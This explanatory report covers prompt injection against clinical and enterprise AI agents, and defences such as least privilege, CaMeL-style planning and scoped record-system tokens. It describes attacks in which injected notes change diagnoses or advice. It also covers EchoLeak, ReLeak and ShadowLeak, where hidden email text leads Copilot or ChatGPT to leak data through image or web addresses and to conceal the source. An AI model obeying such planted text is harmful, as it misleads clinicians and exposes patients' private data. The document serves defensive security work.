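In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) attacked a working application that writes medical reports, then redesigned it and attacked it again. The application turns the details of a hospital visit into a PDF. For suspected Covid-19, it also finds similar chest X-rays in a reference collection and runs Covid-Net, an image classifier that predicts whether the patient has the disease. All the patient records were synthetic.

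The original design, or baseline, had serious faults. It assembled prompts from copies of the data held in the user's browser, outside the database's access controls, so a logged-in user with the right software could read or change those copies. One agent had access to every tool and all the data. The design also reused a single conversation across requests, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report. The redesign changed each of these and added two checks.

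| Baseline | Redesign | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts come from data in the browser | The server builds prompts from the database | Users cannot alter a prompt in transit |
| One agent has all the data | Four agents separately choose the tools, look up the patient, compare X-rays and write the report | Each agent sees only the data for its own step |
| The agent can call every tool | Software enforces a list of permitted tools for each agent | Injected text cannot trigger other tools |
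| Requests share one conversation | Each agent makes a single model call, with no history | One request cannot expose an earlier one |
| Nothing screens the input | A detector scores the request and the visit's text fields | Obvious injections never reach the model |
| Nothing checks the output | Software looks for unauthorised tool calls before it passes the output on | A misused tool does not affect the next step |

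The detector uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It calculates

risk = 0.65 × similarity + 0.35 × anomaly + keywords

Similarity measures how close the text is to 55 known injection phrases, anomaly measures how far it is from ordinary requests, and the last term adds a fixed amount for each type of suspicious word. The application rejects anything that scores 0.70 or more. A false statement written like a doctor's note would probably score low on all three terms, because it looks like the rest of the record.

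Kearns ran both designs on five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). Each model generated 40 ordinary and 40 Covid-19 reports under each design, or 800 in total. The attacks used three entry points, with 20 scenarios for each:

- A logged-in user changes the data that the browser sends to the server.
- Someone adds text to the free-text fields of a hospital visit, for example through a staff account or another system that feeds the record.
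- Someone adds text to a record in the X-ray collection, which the application later retrieves.

The second route is the closest to a malicious referral letter. The first route does not exist in the redesign because nothing from the browser enters its prompts. Kearns therefore tried it only on the baseline, where 59% of attacks succeeded. Each model faced 60 attacks on the baseline and 40 on the redesign, for a total of 500 across all models.

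The redesign reduced the success rate of attacks from 31% to 10% for poisoned reference records and from 42% to 25% for text in clinical fields. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, although reports took longer to produce. The attack success rates are averages across attacks with very different aims.

| Attacker's aim | Successes, baseline | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through clinical fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
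| Change the diagnosis through reference records | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Obtain data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Misuse a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 altered the reported Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. The other three revealed technical details such as the system prompt, and none disclosed a patient record. Attacks through clinical fields changed the diagnosis about as often as before. Two of them, disguised as physician's notes, worked on every model under both designs.

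Least privilege explains much of this pattern. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the attack still fooled the model into trying the forbidden call, but the software blocked it. An attack on the diagnosis needs no extra tool or record, because the report writer's job is to read clinical text and state a conclusion. In the lisinopril task, a clinic could stop a letter from making the agent open a neighbour's chart by withholding access to that chart, but this restriction would not stop the letter from making the agent omit a raised potassium result.

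It is less certain why the reference records became safer while the clinical fields did not. In the redesign, text from the X-ray collection reaches the report writer only through another agent's structured output, whereas the clinical fields reach it directly. Kearns suggests that this explains the difference, but it remains a hypothesis because the logs do not record how each agent handled the text. It is also unclear how much each control contributed. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the baseline. The tool list accounts for six of these and the detector for at most another six. Nobody knows which of the other changes stopped the remaining attacks, of which there were at least 31.

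The study is a single-author preprint, and Kearns designed the defences, wrote the attacks and judged the outcomes alone. All five models are small and cheap, and stronger models might resist better. Each scenario ran once per model, so the 30 attempts to change a diagnosis through clinical fields cover only six scenarios. Kearns also grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the results. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the contrast between actions and conclusions is large and has a plausible cause.

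Sakib and colleagues found a similar weakness in two research systems whose agents discuss a medical case before answering. They tested both systems with Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, two models with downloadable weights. In one example, an added note changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive treatment to reassurance. On exam-style questions, one injected passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in up to 61% of cases. The discussion provided little protection because every agent had read the same passage.

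They also tried seven existing defences. For one of the systems, the best defence against each attack stopped the passages that gave the model an order, but a passage that claimed the backing of experts still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. That passage contained no command for a detector to find, and real charts are full of similar statements.

### What the highest and lowest figures measure

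Lee, Jun and colleagues reported the 94% figure in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with injected text. The conversations covered 12 situations, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and used three older lightweight models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment the attacker wanted.

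The models gave the bad advice in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%) and 4 of the 108 controls. In 75 of the injected conversations, the advice persisted two turns later. Claude 3 Haiku resisted somewhat better than the others, and refused to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy all three times. But when Lee and colleagues tried a refined thalidomide attack on larger models, it succeeded in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Fifteen attempts at one scenario cannot give a reliable rate, but they show that larger models were vulnerable too.

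The 94.4% figure is a poor estimate of how often a malicious letter would work. None of these chatbots read a chart or called a tool. The injected text arrived inside the patient's own message, as if malware in her browser had altered it, so it looked like part of her request. The equivalent attack on the lisinopril agent would use malware in the doctor's browser. A letter reaches the model as retrieved data instead. Developers can label that data and train the model to give it less authority.

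The lowest figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a program checks each tool call so that the user doesn't have to approve it. Another program scans retrieved text for suspicious instructions. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test the agent on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one 10 times. Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's rival agent.

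| Agent and models | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | None added | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | None added | 19.03% |

These models are far more recent than those in the medical studies, and the results show that resistance to injection can improve a great deal. Resistance also varies widely between companies' models, so a clinic's choice of model matters. Some caution is in order because Anthropic paid for the test and makes the agent that did best. The attackers had optimised their text against an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, and might have done better if they had practised on the models in the table. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its automatic review.

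The definition of a successful attack matters even more for the clinic. The scenarios covered coding and browser tasks, and an attack succeeded if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out private data, committing fraud or phishing for a password. These resemble the aims that Kearns's redesign almost eliminated. A letter that made the agent leave out a potassium result would probably not have counted, because the agent would have taken no forbidden action. The automatic check might not help either, because it compares the agent's actions with the user's request, and the doctor did ask for 20 mg.

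The clinic can reasonably infer that a well-defended recent model will rarely send data elsewhere when a letter instructs it to. Anthropic's figures don't show how often the same model would accept a false clinical statement, and the medical studies suggest that this is the harder problem.

### Deciding on the action before reading the chart

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably resist prompt injection. They propose building agents for narrower tasks and designing them so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action once the model has read it. They describe six design patterns, most of which protect the agent by restricting what it can do.

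| Pattern | How it would work for lisinopril | What a malicious letter could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, but the doctor gets no summary |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the chart | Change the contents of a call, such as the dose |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about that one document |
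| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools; another reads the chart but has no tools | Distort whatever the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program that ordinary software runs | Distort any value that the program takes from the letter |
| Context minimisation | The agent service removes the doctor's typed request before the model writes its answer | Everything it could before, as this pattern guards against malicious requests |

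Plan-then-execute suits the lisinopril task quite well. The doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, so the model can plan all three steps before it opens the chart: fetch the results, propose the prescription and draft the message. A letter in the chart cannot then add a fourth step that sends the chart to someone else, but it might still change the dose from 20 mg to 40 mg if the same model fills in the dose after reading the letter.

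Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023, which uses one model to plan and another to read. The planning model receives the doctor's request but not the text of the chart, which it refers to by a label such as "summary 1". The reading model processes that text but cannot call tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot change the plan but can replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will then send them the document.

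CaMeL is the DeepMind researchers' answer to this problem. It combines the two models with a program and a set of rules about where each piece of data may go. For the lisinopril task, the planning model might write something like this:

```
labs    = get_results(patient, ["potassium", "creatinine"])
letters = get_letters(patient)
summary = reading_model("Summarise anything relevant to a higher dose", labs, letters)
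show_doctor(summary)
propose_prescription(patient, "lisinopril", "20 mg once daily")
message = reading_model("Explain this new dose", "20 mg once daily")
propose_message(patient, message)
```

The planning model writes all seven lines before the system opens any part of the chart. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs them one at a time. It tags every value with its source and keeps those tags on anything derived from it, so the summary carries the tags of the letters used to write it. Before each proposal, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that the dose must come from the doctor's request.

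Suppose a letter in the chart contains an instruction to prescribe 40 mg. The reading model may follow it and write a misleading summary, but the dose in the fifth line stays at 20 mg. The letter also can't affect the message to the patient, because the reading model receives only the new dose when drafting it.

If the doctor instead asks for whatever dose the cardiologist recommends, the figure must come from the letter. Under the dual LLM pattern, a forged 40 mg would go straight into the proposal, much like the false address for Bob. CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the dose came from an outside document and could refuse the call or ask the doctor. The clinic would then rely on her judgement again, although the agent service could at least show her where the figure came from.

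*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means outside text cannot change which steps run, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means outside text cannot corrupt the values those steps use. Separating the planning model from the chart provides control-flow integrity, and CaMeL's tags and rules are an attempt at data-flow security.

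A fixed plan can still go wrong when it contains a choice. A doctor might ask the agent to raise a dose only if the patient's potassium is normal. If the program asks the reading model whether it is normal and includes the patient's letters, a malicious letter can change the answer from no to yes. The agent then raises the dose by following a legitimate branch of the planning model's plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The clinic's program could avoid it by comparing the potassium value in the laboratory result with a limit the clinic has set.

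*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an option in FIDES, a design related to CaMeL, that lets yes-or-no values pass a security rule because they carry so little information into later steps. The developers left that option off in their evaluation. A clinic should be wary of it, since a single "yes" may be enough to give a patient a dangerous dose.

These designs also make the agent less useful. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) identifies the main limitation of the dual LLM pattern as the planning model's inability to reason about content it is not allowed to see. If an old letter mentions that the patient's face swelled up on a similar drug, a good assistant would abandon the planned dose increase. A planning model that cannot read the letter can do the same only if it wrote a branch for that case in advance.

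Such branches can multiply quickly. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with tools such as email and calendars, CaMeL's plans contained about five tool calls and four branches. Foerster and colleagues' plans for operating a computer needed about 41 calls and 40 branches, and their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Liu and colleagues' clinical tasks averaged 27 tool calls, which suggests that many would be harder to plan in advance than AgentDojo's. But programmers can write sensible rules more easily for a clinical agent than for one that operates a computer, because a tool that creates a prescription has a clear meaning, while the meaning of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen.

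Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. Willison worries about this, and about users being asked for approval so often that they approve everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues share the second concern. It has some experimental support, since Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands.

### Checking what the model concludes

CaMeL does little to prevent the most serious failure in the clinic's ranking. In the program above, a sentence in a letter can still cause the reading model to omit the raised potassium from the summary. The doctor then lets the increase go ahead, and every step of the plan has run correctly.

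Kearns suggests a partial solution, which nobody has yet tested in that application. Values from trusted tools should bypass the language model, and software should check anything the model writes about them against the originals. The lisinopril agent could copy the potassium value directly from the laboratory's Observation and display it beside the summary, so the doctor would see the number even if a letter had distorted the summary. If the summary described a value above the clinic's limit as normal, the agent service would flag the contradiction.

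This works less well for opinions. If a letter falsely claims that a specialist has approved a higher dose despite the patient's potassium level, the chart has no number to check the claim against. Sakib and colleagues designed a defence for statements like this after testing a model that had followed an injected passage. When they asked it to check the passage separately against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. The model was able to spot the problem but did not do so while answering the main question.

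Their defence runs after the system has made its first decision:

1. A model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A second check asks whether any of the judgements supports the decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the model compares each judgement with the findings, without seeing the decision.
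4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

On examination questions, this defence reduced the attack success rate to 4–7% and lowered accuracy without an attack by at most 0.4 percentage points. It was weaker on *MPIB* (2026), a medical prompt-injection benchmark that includes unsafe recommendations in retrieved documents. Systems in that benchmark write free-text advice, which is closer to what the lisinopril agent does. The share of harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%, which is still too high for a clinic to rely on this check alone.

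The defence also depends on the findings being genuine. The checker would probably use a forged laboratory report with a normal potassium value as evidence. The clinic can reduce that risk by accepting potassium values only from the laboratory's own connection to the record system, because far fewer people can write to that connection than can send the clinic a letter.

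## How a read-only assistant leaked data

An instruction hidden in a letter can distort the agent's answer and can also make that answer carry data out of the clinic, even if the agent has no write tools. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chat history.

### What failed in EchoLeak

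Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported the flaw in Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes their demonstration. An outside attacker emailed a company's employee, who later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot only searched and answered, but private data still reached the attacker's server.

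The first failure was at the equivalent of the record-to-prompt boundary. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions let the email through because it read like a normal request to the employee. Copilot's search then retrieved the email alongside internal documents. The access permissions worked correctly, since the employee was entitled to read all of it, but they could not separate the outsider's text from the company's private data once both were in the prompt. The model followed the email's instructions and put private data into the web address of an image in its answer.

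The other failures were at the answer-to-screen boundary. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers missed some forms of link. The employee's browser then tried to load the image. Its list of approved image sources did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft service that fetches web content on request. This service passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker.

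The employee did not have to click anything, because browsers load images automatically when they display a page. An approval step would not have helped, because Copilot had not proposed a change to approve. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image. The email also included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email as a source. Ravia knew of no setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack.

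Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its research. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. For about four months, though, customers had depended entirely on Microsoft for a fix.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, a high one (GCVE, 2025). Both rated it equally easy to exploit, but Microsoft rated the impact higher because it also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a slight risk to data integrity. Nagaraja and Bahsi gave the same 7.5, with the same exploitability ratings, to prompt injection against a system with no defences. Copilot had defences, but the attack got past all of them.

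### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the general condition for this kind of theft. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. That claim is doubtful, because Willison's list of similar flaws covers more than a dozen products and goes back to April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that EchoLeak was the first such flaw found in a widely used product to work without depending on specific user behaviour.

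The lisinopril agent reads charts that contain text from outsiders, so it meets the first two conditions by design. The clinic usually has more freedom to restrict how data can leave. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by closing the route the data had taken. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. With such a product in place, an attacker could keep sending letters until one got through.

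Closing one route still leaves others open. In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each began with an email and needed no click or approval. The first sent data through an image address, the second through a document Copilot created, and the third through the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

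ReLeak is also a reason not to rely on the near-zero success rates in Anthropic's commissioned test, which covered a different company's coding agent. Microsoft's detector missed the new emails even though the company had known about EchoLeak for more than a year.

### Ways out of the clinic's agent

The lisinopril agent could send data out through at least six channels, depending on which features the clinic turns on. An approval card would normally cover two of them.

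| Channel | How chart data could leave | Does the card cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears | No |
| Link in an answer | The doctor clicks a link whose address contains patient data | No |
| Web search | The agent puts patient details into a query or a web address | No, because a search does not change the record |
| Message to the patient | The text contains another patient's results, or a link with data in its address | Yes |
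| Referral letter | The agent includes private notes that the other hospital does not need | Yes, before the clinic sends it |
| Error report | The agent service crashes and sends part of the prompt to an outside monitoring company | No |

Suppose the doctor sees and approves two correct cards, one for lisinopril 20 mg and one for a short message to the patient. By then, loading an image in the summary of results could already have sent the patient's potassium value and a psychiatric note to a stranger's server. Fixing the agent's plan before it reads the chart, as CaMeL does, would not by itself prevent this, because showing the summary to the doctor is a legitimate step in the plan.

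The card can also come too late for the two channels it does cover. If it displays images in the patient message, the browser may send the data while the doctor is still deciding. A referral letter could also leak data before the doctor approves it if the clinic's document store automatically opens links in drafts. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot saved a file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's background software then followed the link, which could happen even after the chat had ended, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*.

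Web search needs separate attention because the assistant's web requests may never pass through the clinic's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the tool to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

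Unlike the other channels, error reports send data to a company that the clinic or its software supplier has chosen, where an outsider could not easily collect it. But an ordinary programming error can still trigger a report that copies part of a chart to another organisation.

### What it costs to close them

The least disruptive control is to block images from outside the clinic's own systems. The doctor might lose a diagram from a published guideline, but the clinic can still show X-rays from its own server. This would have stopped the automatic version of EchoLeak, but Ravia's team also had a version that used a link, which worked only if the employee clicked it.

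Plain-text output blocks both images and links, because the browser does not interpret any of the model's answer as formatting. The doctor could still copy an address into her browser, but she would have to do so deliberately. However, a long list of results is harder to scan without a table, and a doctor about to raise a lisinopril dose needs to notice a high potassium value. The clinic can avoid much of this problem by having the agent service build the table from the coded results. The service can also link each value to the original Observation, since the model would have no control over the address.

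An allow-list limits the destinations that the software may contact, but it can fail. EchoLeak got past Copilot's list of about 30 image sources through a single service that forwarded requests. In ReLeak, Microsoft's search engine Bing forwarded a request in a similar way. The clinic's agent does far less than Copilot, so its list could contain little more than the clinic's server and the record system. Somebody has to maintain the list, and a feature may stop working when a supplier changes its address. A list in the doctor's browser would not have stopped ShadowLeak, so the clinic also has to apply the list to requests from the agent service and get the model provider to restrict requests from its own servers.

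The clinic can require the agent service to remove the web search tool from any session that opens a chart. The service would do this before the first search of the record, so an instruction in a letter could not bring the tool back. The doctor could then not ask in the same session whether recent guidance recommends another blood test after a dose increase. She would have to open a separate session and leave out the patient's details, or use a drug reference stored at the clinic, which somebody must keep up to date.

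The clinic could also keep outside text away from the model. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some contexts, but they acknowledge that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Removing chart text from error reports is less risky for patients, although it makes faults harder to trace.

For the lisinopril agent, plain text and the rule about web search are probably worth their drawbacks, because both remove a channel without anyone having to recognise an attack. Messages and referral letters have to remain, since their purpose is to send information out. The agent service can restrict each message to the current patient's portal account and remove any link that the service did not create.

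EchoLeak could also raise the answer-to-screen boundary in the clinic's ranking, where it scored 36 on the assumption that one patient's results would leak. Ravia says the attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the whole chat history. If a doctor used one conversation for a full day of appointments, a single image could carry data from many charts. Harm would then rise from 2 to 3 and the product from 36 to 54, the same as record-to-prompt. Starting a new conversation for each patient keeps harm at 2. If plain text also reduces reachability from 2 to 1, the product falls to 18.

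### Confidential emails and a fault without an attacker

An ordinary software fault can also expose data. Microsoft lets organisations set a rule that stops Copilot from processing emails with a confidential label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some of these emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

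"Leak" overstates what happened, because no outsider is known to have received anything. Microsoft said that nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). A notice about the fault also appeared on an NHS England support dashboard. The NHS said that the emails had remained accessible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed, according to a BBC report cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026). But the rule was meant to keep the emails out of Copilot altogether, and it failed without any malicious text.

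A clinic might use a similar rule to keep psychiatric notes away from the lisinopril agent. If the rule failed, the notes would enter the prompt and go to the model provider. The doctor's permissions would not prevent this, because she is allowed to read the notes. She would not see an approval card either, because the agent would only be reading.

As a further safeguard, NHS England tells staff that Copilot agents should not access patient record systems. This matters more as use grows. *Microsoft rolls out Copilot AI tools to over half a million NHS* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that NHS England was deploying Copilot to 505,000 staff. Emails between staff can still contain patient details, so the guidance reduces the risk without removing it.

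The clinic can easily test its own rule. Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented project and asked Copilot about it after the fix had arrived. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The clinic could run the same test with a fictional patient after every software update, but it should set a stricter standard for the reply, because even confirming that a psychiatric note exists can reveal something private.

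Even when every exclusion works, the agent can access anything else its user is allowed to open. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports security experts' concern that Copilot respects employees' permissions but those permissions are often too broad. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity explains that broad permissions mattered less before because permission systems relied on inconvenience to discourage curious people, whereas agents don't get tired. A clinic employee who would never have read through a neighbour's 200-page chart could get a summary of it from the agent with one question.

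## Credentials, permissions and audit trails at the record system

How much such a question can retrieve depends on the permissions of the access token, a string of characters that the agent service attaches to every request to the clinical data backend. The backend answers anyone who presents a valid token and usually cannot identify the holder, much as a hotel door opens for anyone with the key card. The clinic should therefore consider what a thief could do with a token when choosing one for the lisinopril task.

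### How the agent gets its token

Many record systems issue these tokens under SMART on FHIR, a set of rules for using OAuth with FHIR data, which HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines. When the doctor starts the agent from an open chart, the process works roughly like this:

1. The record system gives the agent service a code that stands for the doctor's current session.
2. The agent service returns the code and asks for particular permissions, called scopes.
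3. The record system's authorisation server checks the doctor's login, decides which scopes to grant and issues the token. Its reply also identifies the patient whose chart is open.
4. The agent service attaches the token to each request until the token expires.

A scope such as `patient/Observation.rs` has three parts. The first sets whose data the token covers. `patient/` means one patient, `user/` means everything the signed-in person can open, and `system/` is for programs that run without a person. The second is the type of resource. The letters at the end stand for the permitted actions, chosen from create, read, update, delete and search. This scope lets the agent read and search one patient's observations. A filter can narrow it further. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which adapts FHIR for the United States, gives the example of a scope that covers only laboratory results.

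An asterisk in place of the resource type covers every type the server offers, including any that it adds later. If a hospital started storing genetic data in its FHIR server, a token with `patient/*.rs` would give access to it. HL7 advises developers not to use the asterisk merely for convenience. The authorisation server can also grant more than the agent service requested, so the service should check each new token and reject any that is too broad.

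### Three tokens for one dose change

The clinic could give the agent any of three tokens for the lisinopril task. A service token belongs to the agent itself and covers the whole clinic. A clinician token gives the agent the same access as the doctor. A patient token covers only the open chart and the few resource types that the task needs:

```
Service token:     system/*.cruds

Clinician token:   user/*.cruds

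Patient token:     patient/Observation.rs  (laboratory results only)
                   patient/MedicationRequest.crs
                   patient/Communication.c
```

Developers like service tokens because a token set up once works for everyone, even when no doctor has signed in. HL7 intends them for jobs such as monitoring every laboratory result for dangerous values. In the lisinopril task, a doctor is at the screen, so the agent doesn't need a service token.

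Suppose a clinic has ten doctors, each responsible for 2,000 of its 20,000 patients. Each doctor sees four patients an hour, and every token lasts an hour. A thief might steal one token, or break into the agent service and copy every token still valid.

| Token | Charts exposed by one stolen token | Charts exposed if the thief copies them all |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Clinician | 2,000, or 20,000 if any doctor may open any chart | 20,000 |
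| Patient | 1, in part | 40, in part |

Many clinics let doctors open the charts of each other's patients so they can cover absences. At these clinics, a clinician token exposes as many charts as a service token.

The figure of 40 holds only if old tokens stop working. Many applications also keep a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. SMART Health IT's *Best Practices in Authorization for SMART on FHIR EHRs* distinguishes refresh tokens that work only while the user is online from those that keep working afterwards. If the agent service kept one of the second kind for every visit, it would collect 280 in a seven-hour day. Within about 14 five-day weeks, it could hold working tokens for every chart in the clinic. The lisinopril agent has no reason to read a chart after the doctor has signed out, so it should request only online access.

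With the patient token, the agent-to-backend score for the theft of a single token falls from 36 to 24, because harm drops from 3 to 2. The score for a break-in at the agent service stays at 36, because 40 charts still count as many.

Products for patients already use patient tokens. According to TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data*, patients whose practices use athenahealth's record system can connect their records to Claude. They sign in with their athenahealth account, choose what to share and can withdraw access at any time. A doctor's agent needs a new token for each patient, but it can get one automatically whenever the doctor starts it from that patient's chart.

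The patient token still permits more than the task requires. HL7 notes that an app with permission to add blood pressure readings can add any other observation too. Likewise, permission to create a MedicationRequest covers any drug at any dose. To mark the old 10 mg prescription as stopped, the agent would also need update permission, which would let it alter everything else on the patient's medication list. The clinic may prefer to let the doctor stop the old prescription herself.

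Narrow permissions can also hide information from the agent without warning. HL7 explains that a server may answer a search with "200 OK", the code for success, after leaving out results that the user is not allowed to see. If the server withheld a potassium result, the agent could tell the doctor that the patient had no recent potassium test. The agent service should therefore display "no results available to this agent" rather than "no results", and the clinic should test whether the token covers everything a doctor would check before raising the dose.

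### Why the backend must check every request

Norm Hardy described the original confused deputy in 1988. His company's compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

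An agent with a service token has the same weakness. Suppose a receptionist who may see appointments but not psychiatric notes asks the agent to summarise a patient's history. The agent service searches with its own token, which covers everything, so the backend returns the notes. The only remaining protection would be a check in the agent service or, worse, a line in the system prompt telling the model what receptionists may know. With a token that carries the receptionist's own rights, the backend would withhold the notes.

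A clinician token solves the receptionist problem but does not protect against a malicious letter. If a letter leads the agent to open a neighbour's chart, the backend would allow the request because the doctor is entitled to make it. The backend would reject the same request under a patient token.

The backend has to check each request even if the agent service does too, because a thief with the token can bypass the agent service's checks and a programming error may skip them. The backend should confirm that the token is genuine and current, that its scopes cover the action, that the request concerns the right patient, and that the doctor still has the necessary rights. HL7 leaves the last check to the record system because neither SMART nor FHIR describes what a particular doctor may do. SMART also provides token introspection, which lets a server look up a token's scopes, user and patient.

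These checks also catch some accidents. If the doctor has opened the chart of patient 1234 and the model puts patient 1243 in a tool call, the backend refuses the call. It would not refuse if the doctor had opened the wrong chart, because the token would then be for the wrong patient.

### Stolen tokens and the approval card

Drift, Salesloft's chat agent for company websites, held OAuth tokens that connected it to many customers' Salesforce accounts, where they kept their sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that thieves used stolen tokens to export data from these accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Google estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations.

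Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which holds its code, between March and June. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens, without having to deceive the chat agent. Salesforce received requests with valid permission from an application its customers had approved. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other services, so one set of stolen credentials could lead to more.

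Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The thieves had deleted the records of their export jobs, but Google said the logs remained intact, so customers could still investigate what data had been stolen.

A thief who stole the lisinopril agent's token could also bypass the approval card, because the card is part of the agent service and the thief would send requests straight to the backend. With the clinician token, one POST request could create an order for lisinopril 40 mg in the doctor's name. No card would appear on anyone's screen, so the doctor couldn't catch the order by reading her cards carefully.

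The clinic can reduce the danger by separating read permission from write permission. While the model works, the agent service would hold a read-only token. When the doctor approves the card, the authorisation server would issue a second token that can create a prescription for this patient and expires within minutes. A thief who copied the stored tokens could then read some charts but would rarely find one that can write. An attacker in full control of the agent service could still wait for the doctor to approve 20 mg, then submit a prescription for 40 mg.

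To prevent that as well, the doctor would have to approve the order in software that the agent service does not control. One possible way is to use the "intent" element of a FHIR prescription. The agent's token could carry a scope such as `patient/MedicationRequest.c?intent=proposal`, which would let the agent create proposals but not orders. The doctor would then have to leave the agent's window and sign the order in the record system, using her own login. The clinic would have to test whether its server applies such filters to new resources, because HL7 has not yet settled which filters every server should support.

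Some simpler measures limit what a stolen token is worth:

- The authorisation server can replace the refresh token each time the agent service uses it. If a thief and the service both use the same one, the second attempt fails and reveals the theft. HL7 recommends ending the application's access at that point. This does not help against a thief who uses only the access token.
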